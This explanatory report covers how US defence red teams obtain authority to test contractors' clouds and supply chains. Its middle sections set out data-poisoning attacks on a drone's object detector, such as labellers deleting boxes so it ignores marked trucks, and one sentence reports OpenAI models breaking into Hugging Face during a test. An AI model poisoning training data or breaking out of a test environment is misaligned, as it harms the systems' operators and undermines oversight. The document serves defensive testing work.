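Instruction 8585.01, the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), governs the department's certified red teams. Each team needs a certificate from the NSA and accreditation from US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations. The team may then work across the department's networks, but the authorizing officials for those networks must still approve its access for each event. A Navy team working on the Air Force's part of the network would also need explicit authorization from the head of Cyber Command.

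None of this gives a team authority over a company's private network. A rented cloud account is less clear, because the department's official dictionary defines its network to include leased computing services. The instruction could therefore apply to the account and determine which military officials must approve an attack. Their approval still wouldn't bind the cloud company, which owns the machines.

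Red teams work in three roles. As testers, they attack a system that the department is still buying, and may work openly alongside its owners. As assessors, they attack live networks while only a few "trusted agents" know what they are doing. As aggressors, they play the enemy in military exercises. A secret attack can still have a company's consent, because its executives can agree to it months ahead without telling the staff who watch for intruders.

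For each test, the system's owner and the test team sign rules of engagement, which list what the team may and may not attack. In Manual 5000.103, the Department of War requires reviewers to evaluate this agreement in full before a government developmental test. If the test links several sites, the team needs connection agreements between them as well as permission to operate on any outside network.

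Rules of engagement usually also give the dates of the test, the addresses the attack will come from, any forbidden methods and the people who can stop the test. For the drone, they might let the team steal a registry password and upload a harmless test model, but forbid it from changing any model that operational drones will download. They would also need to cover how the team handles any data it comes across that belongs to other people.

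Written limits need technical ones behind them, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test showed.

Red teams must also report their activities to the headquarters that defends the department's networks, so that its staff can tell a test from a real attack. A cloud company also needs to tell the two apart, because its security staff might respond to an unexplained intrusion by shutting down the drone programme's account or spending days investigating.

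### What can a contract add?

A contract can provide consent before anyone has planned a particular test. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103 tells cyber working groups to seek terms that would give the government physical access down to the servers, routers and switches, and under which contractors would supply tools and resources for government-led tests in their facilities. Where applicable, the government could also get source code or the right to reverse-engineer software.

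These terms go well beyond what the standard clauses provide:

| Standard clause | What the government gets | Would it allow an attack on the training server? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of supplies | The right to inspect and test the goods it is buying, including during manufacture | No, unless the server is part of the delivery |
| Safeguarding defence information | A report within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident, preserved copies of the affected systems, and access for forensic analysis | No, it applies after someone else has attacked |
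| Assessment of contractors' security | Access to facilities, systems and staff to check compliance with NIST's rules | Probably not |
| Cloud services | Access to government data, staff and facilities for audits, investigations, inspections and similar activities | Unclear |

The cloud clause is the least certain, because the Department of Defense has since rewritten the part of its acquisition rules that covers information technology, in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*. The table gives the clause's terms before that rewrite.

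Under the older wording, the department could argue that a penetration test is "similar" to an inspection. A cloud company could reply that inspections don't involve stealing passwords or trying to take over servers. The dispute might never reach a judge, since both sides would probably prefer to negotiate, but a test team can't rely on a clause that its own lawyers interpret in two ways when it plans a test.

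The manual's suggested wording could lead to a similar dispute. A right of physical access lets a government engineer into the server room but doesn't necessarily let a red team attack the servers from outside. The term on government-led tests comes closer to consent, though a contractor might agree to "support" a test and later refuse the team's methods. The drone programme would do better to name the training servers, the registry and the labelling site in the contract, list the permitted methods and specify who pays if a test causes an outage.

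The department can't impose these terms on its own. The manual describes what officials should seek, but the contractor can refuse or raise its price.

### Testing inside a commercial cloud

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. The company protects the buildings, the physical servers, the hypervisor and the control plane, the system customers use to create and manage their rented machines. The customer protects what it puts in the cloud. The drone's contractor is therefore at fault if it leaves a folder of model files open to the public, while the cloud company is at fault if a flaw in the hypervisor lets a stranger read those files from a neighbouring account. The split depends on the service, since a customer renting finished software controls much less than one renting a bare machine.

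The main cloud companies' testing rules follow the same split. As of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers test their own rented machines without asking first, at least for common services. Amazon barred customers from testing its infrastructure or the cloud services it ran, and required approval for covert red-team exercises. Microsoft let testers try to break out of some shared services, but anyone who succeeded had to stop and report it, and nobody could deliberately open another customer's data. Google required that tests affect only the customer's own projects. A government contract can replace these public rules with special terms.

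Under Amazon's public rules, a red team with the contractor's permission could look for open folders, try stolen passwords and move the "champion" alias in a registry the contractor set up on a rented machine. These tests would cover many of the most likely ways into the drone's model files, but they would not show whether an enemy could reach the files through Amazon's control plane, where one intrusion might expose every customer.

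The companies have good reasons for their limits on testing. A flooding attack can slow the service for hospitals and banks on the same network. A tester who escaped from one account might see other customers' data, which the company has promised to protect. If thousands of customers attacked the control plane whenever they liked, the company's security staff would struggle to spot a real enemy. A military red team that found a serious flaw would know how to break into a service used around the world, and the company would have to trust the team to keep that secret.

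These reasons are weaker in clouds built for classified work, where the other customers are also government agencies. But the company may use much of the same software there as in its public cloud, so it still cares who learns about the flaws.

Outside assessors already test some parts of commercial cloud systems that customers are not allowed to test. They do this for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which agencies share security approvals for unclassified cloud services. FedRAMP has generally required a penetration test before approval and another every year. Its guidance calls for attacks from one customer's account against another customer's account and against the cloud company's management systems.

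The cloud company normally hires the assessor, and the two agree on the scope beforehand. Under the U.S. Code's *Independent assessment* section, assessors may analyse and validate "security assessment materials provided by cloud service providers". An annual test of this kind is good evidence that a company has dealt with known weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it could withstand a patient, well-funded enemy trying to avoid detection.

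In 2019 the department tried to close this gap with an addendum on commercial clouds to its cybersecurity test guidebook. The addendum was advice to programmes, so it could not give testers access to a cloud if the contract kept them out.

The Department of Defense's February 2024 memorandum, *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings*, made some of the advice mandatory. It required military departments and agencies to ensure that every cloud contract included independent testing by a certified red team that imitates real threats. Commercial firms could run penetration tests, but only the department's own red teams could do red-team work. Contracts also had to describe the accreditation boundary so that both sides knew where a test would end.

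Under the same memorandum, penetration testers need written approval from the "mission owner", the military organization that uses the cloud service. They also need the cloud company's consent, which has to come from the contract. The Department of Defense set the memorandum to expire in February 2025 and planned to move its rules into two permanent documents. It is unclear whether the department did so in time or extended the memorandum.

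### What did Congress change?

Testers had complained about cloud contracts for years. After fiscal 2020, the operational test office wrote that realistic tests of one planned cloud for office software would "require appropriate agreements" with the providers, as MeriTalk reported. A year later, it found that existing contracts did not let the department independently assess infrastructure owned by cloud vendors, even though it was storing highly sensitive classified data there. The office recommended renegotiating the contracts. Nickolas Guertin, who later led the office, called the restriction "a severe limitation" at his confirmation hearing, according to Nextgov's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022). In his view, the only way to learn whether a system can withstand a cyberattack is to attack it in a test environment.

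In December 2022, Congress passed section 1553 of the fiscal 2023 defence authorization act. The section, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until June 2023, to put in place a policy and a plan for testing commercial clouds that hold its classified data. The policy must require new contracts to permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the cloud infrastructure, including the control plane, the hypervisor and the supporting systems, which public testing rules tend to put off limits.

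The law also defines a threat-realistic assessment as one that imitates advanced state enemies, such as Russia and China, and includes both cooperative penetration tests and attacks without notice. In the attacks without notice, the department's staff try to "penetrate and gain control of" the company's facilities, networks, systems and defences. For existing contracts, the department only had to explain how it meant to amend them. It may waive the requirements if its chief information officer and the director of operational testing both agree.

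Section 1553 still relies on consent. It requires the department to get permission by contract, but it doesn't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or let a red team attack a company that has refused. A year earlier, Congress had likewise told Cyber Command to set up a voluntary process for working with private companies, and specified that the provision did not authorize the command to conduct operations inside the United States.

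Adding the testing terms to contracts was going to be slow. Alex Rossino, an analyst at the research company Deltek, expected the department to have to review dozens or even hundreds of cloud contracts, according to Nextgov's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023). The largest was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. The department had awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle earlier in the month the law took effect, so the rule for new contracts did not apply to it. Rossino thought the department would instead add the terms to individual orders under that contract.

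It is hard to tell from public documents how far this has gone. DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* marks section 1553 as "Complete" in a table of tasks from Congress. That probably means the department delivered its policy and plan, but it doesn't show how many contracts now permit attacks. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* still describes testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

DOT&E listed special reports in 2024 on assessments of Oracle's cloud infrastructure and of Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud for office work. The Oracle report's title suggests that the team examined more than the department's own accounts. It doesn't indicate whether the team attacked the hypervisor or control plane, or whether Oracle's defenders knew about the assessment in advance.

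Section 1553 may not cover the cloud where the drone's detector is trained, because the law applies only to clouds that store or process classified data. It would help if the programme fine-tuned the detector on secret footage in a government-run cloud account. But if the contractor trained it on unclassified commercial satellite pictures in an account it rented itself, the law wouldn't apply. The testers would then depend on the contract between the contractor and the cloud company, which the two companies might have agreed years earlier without the department's involvement.

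## How can testers cover the parts they may not attack?

Testers who can't get permission to attack the drone's labelling firm or training cloud can still find out what an attack there would do. They can assume one has succeeded, poison a copy of the pipeline, observe the contractor's own tests, talk through an attack with the people it would affect, or check records of where the data came from. Each method leaves out part of the attack, usually the break-in.

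### Dividing an attack into stages

Suppose an enemy wants the drone's detector to ignore trucks with a mark on the roof, and plans to do it by deleting boxes at the labelling firm. The chance that the plan works is

*a* × *s* × *l* × *t* × *m*

where *a* is the chance that the enemy gets access to the labels, *s* that enough false labels get past the reviewers, *l* that the detector learns the rule, *t* that this detector passes its acceptance test, and *m* that a crew using it misses the trucks. Each chance assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

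A start-to-finish attack on the live system would test all five together. Department of War Manual 5000.103 lets developmental testers split a test into separate events, and add software test results and simulations when a full attack would be too risky. The combined data must be as useful as data from "a single, unified test event." They can meet that standard only if each stage starts with what the previous one produced. For example, if reviewers let 20 false labels through but the next team trains its detector on 500, the two results come from different attacks.

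### What each substitute can show

A white card lets testers skip part of an attack and start from its result. For the drone, the card might state that an enemy has already poisoned version 13. Engineers load a backdoored detector onto a test drone, and a crew flies it over a range where some trucks have marked roofs. The crew also flies with a clean detector, because crews miss some trucks even without an attack. The flights show how many more trucks the crew misses with the poisoned version, whether anyone notices the problem on the raw video, and how long it takes to go back to version 12.

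The card sets *a*, *s*, *l* and *t* to 1 and measures only *m*. If crews miss the marked trucks in eight flights out of ten, the programme learns that a poisoned detector would do serious harm, but not how hard it would be to poison. Ten flights is also a small sample. Even if no crew noticed the fault, the true share that would notice could be as high as 26 percent.

The Department of War says testers may use a white card when the system is too fragile or too important to attack, or when the team has failed to get in but people still want to know how the system would respond. It doesn't list lack of legal permission as a reason. But test reports must describe "behaviors associated with supply chain white cards," so the department evidently expects testers to use them for suppliers.

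A card can also exaggerate the threat, because whoever writes it decides how well the backdoor works. Testers who control the training can build a detector that ignores nearly every marked truck. When Liezenga and colleagues attacked military vehicle detectors by altering only the training data, they succeeded about half the time at best.

Developmental testers can build a more realistic detector by copying the pipeline onto a closed range, where they need no authorization or certified red team. They could train 25 detectors, five each with 0, 10, 50, 250 and 500 false labels. The five with no false labels would show how much detectors differ by chance, and the rest would show roughly how many false labels the attack needs. If it needs 250 and the firm's reviewers let only 20 through, one dishonest labeller would pose little threat.

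The copied pipeline has to resemble the original. If the original removes near-duplicate frames and the copy doesn't, for example, the copy might train on hundreds of poisoned frames that the original would have discarded. The Department of War wants testers to check weaknesses found in simulations against tests of the actual system, which is hard to do when they built the copy because they couldn't attack the original. They could at least use the copy to train a detector on unpoisoned data and check whether it performs like the contractor's.

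The exemption for closed ranges also doesn't require a contractor to hand anything over. Working groups are supposed to seek contract terms for access to the contractor's test laboratories and for delivery of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a system. Testers should record the hashes of poisoned detectors and have the real registry reject those detectors, in case somebody uploads one by mistake.

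The contractor can test the real servers, which a test range can only imitate. Government observers can check how well the contractor's team detects tampering, even though the contractor chooses where to search. With the agreement of one senior manager, the observers could secretly alter ten training files before the team begins its search. If the team finds eight, its true detection rate is probably between 44 and 97 percent. Ten files give only a rough estimate, but a team that found just one would probably miss more than half of similar tampering by an enemy.

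A tabletop exercise is cheaper, and the labelling firm's managers can take part because nobody attacks their computers. The referee might announce that a labeller has been taking bribes since March. The players then have to work out who can find that labeller's images, who has the authority to withdraw version 13, and whether the firm's contract requires it to tell the programme. The players' estimates of how likely the attack is are still opinions, so the department lists a separate type of test, in which testers try out the exercise's findings on equipment.

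Testers can check provenance records by sampling. They might pick 60 training images at random and ask the programme to show who filmed each one, who labelled or changed it, and which models were trained on it. If all 60 histories are complete, probably no more than about 5 percent of the whole set have gaps, though an image with a complete history can still have a false label.

### A test plan for the drone

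The plan below covers the five places the drone's testers can't attack by default. It assumes the contractor and the labelling firm will cooperate but won't let a government team attack them.

| Place | Substitute | Evidence it yields | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data repository | False labels planted in a copy on a closed range | How many the attack needs, and whether the programme's data checks notice them | The real repository keeps intruders out |
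| Labelling firm | A trial batch in which one labeller, with the firm's consent, enters false labels; a tabletop exercise with the managers | How many false labels reviewers catch, and who would report a problem | No labeller would take a bribe |
| Training cloud | The contractor's own penetration test, with government observers and planted changes | Weak accounts and settings, and how well the contractor spots tampering | The cloud company's shared systems are secure |
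| Model registry | A white card saying that an intruder has replaced the approved detector | Whether the update system and drone accept it, and how long recovery takes | The registry is hard (or easy) to break into |
| Update server | A copy on a closed range | Whether it rejects unsigned, outdated and mismatched files | Nobody can misuse an account on the real server |

The testers would start with the tabletop exercise and a sample of the provenance records, since both need little equipment and might change the rest of the plan.

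The labelling trial comes next. Suppose 410 of one labeller's 500 false launcher labels survive, as in the earlier calculation, and detectors trained on these labels find only 8 of the 50 launchers in the acceptance test, below the pass mark of 45. The acceptance test has stopped the attack, so testers don't need to fly those detectors.

The testers then try the marked trucks. The labeller deletes the boxes around 250 of them, and 205 of the deletions remain in the data. Engineers on the range train ten detectors with this data, and five learn to ignore trucks with the mark. All five pass the acceptance test because it includes no marked trucks. One of the five serves as the white card for the flights, and crews miss the marked trucks in eight flights out of ten.

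For this second attack, *s* and *t* are close to 1, *l* is about 0.5 and *m* is about 0.8, so the chance of success is roughly 0.4 × *a*. These are rough values from one batch, ten detectors and ten flights, but *a*, the enemy's chance of getting access, is much more uncertain because nobody has measured it. The risk is 0.04 percent if *a* is 1 in 1,000 and 8 percent if it is 1 in 5.

The programme can still use these results to choose defences. If having three people label each image cut *s* from 1 to 0.1, the risk from this route would fall by 90%, whether *a* was large or small. The enemy might then attack the registry instead, so the programme would need to make the same comparison for the other routes.

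Reports have to state, preferably next to the result, where the testers used white cards. For example, an authorizing official can use this finding: "Crews missed the marked trucks in eight of ten flights. Testers assumed that an enemy had already poisoned the detector." If the report left out the assumption, the official might think that the testers had broken in.

### What is DARPA's SABER programme trying?

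There is little public evidence on how attacks on AI work outside the laboratory. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, researchers have mostly tried data poisoning, misleading patches and model theft in simulations or carefully controlled surroundings, and the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." The experiments with T-shirts and hats provide some evidence on physical triggers outside the laboratory, but they used video of people in everyday places.

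SABER is meant to build an AI red team that serves as a model for others, and to equip it to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, told DARPA that there was no well-developed capability for assessing such systems already in use. The red team is to examine autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, a report on the original notice from January 2025.

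The test systems are RACER, a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors, not just one. It planned to provide different amounts of information about the systems to see how much an attacker's access matters. It also planned to form the red team from several winning bidders, so a company that knew only conventional hacking could still compete.

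The drone's testers could use some of this. Paint that stands out to a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one, so a drone that carries both might still find the marked truck. The testers could also write one white card for an enemy who has copied the detector and another for an enemy who has only watched the drone fly.

These documents describe DARPA's plans but report no findings. The department's public HEART tool doesn't cover the parts testers may not attack, because it runs only evasion attacks on a finished model.

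### Who checks the assumptions?

Substitutes for a direct attack need more outside scrutiny than the attack itself would. An independent reviewer has to check whether the white card was realistic, whether the range copy matched the real pipeline, and what the contractor left out of its test. For major weapons, much of that work falls to the operational test office, DOT&E, which has lost most of its civilian staff.

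On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (Military Times, 2026). His memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year.

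Some positions have since returned. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. (The audit's breakdown by area accounts for only 89 of the original 126 positions.)

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| All areas listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

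The cyber unit has nearly recovered, so the cuts may have hurt cyber testing less than one would expect from the totals. But the drone would probably belong to air warfare, which has fewer than half its former positions. The reorganization also abolished the directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which probably had expertise on AI.

DOT&E had about two programmes to oversee for each civilian position before the cuts, and nearly four in January 2026. Its action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the data were in a repository managed by a contractor whose work had stopped. Reductions in secure office space made it harder to oversee classified work.

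DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. A new drone could easily take that route. Manual 5000.103 would still require developmental cyber tests, but DOT&E might never see the white cards used in them.

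GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The military services' own test organizations still run the operational tests, so the cuts mainly weaken the check on their work.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for greatly reducing, "if not eliminating," the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and for using contractors' data in operational assessments. That could give operational testers a much earlier look at the drone's training pipeline. It would also leave DOT&E, now a smaller office, judging more data it didn't collect. The report also calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, including the means to imitate threats that use AI.

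Congress has objected to the cuts. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act requires the department to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress also gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but had not received the report by May 2026. The department said it had based the cuts on a "comprehensive internal review" but refused to release the review, according to an earlier letter from the same office.

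### The missing reports

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026. On August 17 the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has published copies. By the end of August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers needed a department access card to open the collection.

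The department called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities. The concern has some merit because unclassified findings can reveal more when combined, which is the reasoning behind classification by compilation. But DOT&E wrote these reports for the public, and any serious adversary could have saved them years ago. Removing old reports protects little unless the office also stops publishing new ones.

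That would be hard to reconcile with the law. On August 12 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross reminded Hegseth that DOT&E must give Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on sharing. POGO says another law requires the department to post such reports on a public website. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts, and to answer 26 questions by August 26.

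Testers with access cards can still read the reports, but many suppliers and outside researchers can't. The public evidence that testers attacked the F-35's reprogramming laboratory in 2019 comes from these reports. A programme that wanted to use that precedent to persuade a labelling firm to accept a test might now have to send the firm to POGO's copies.
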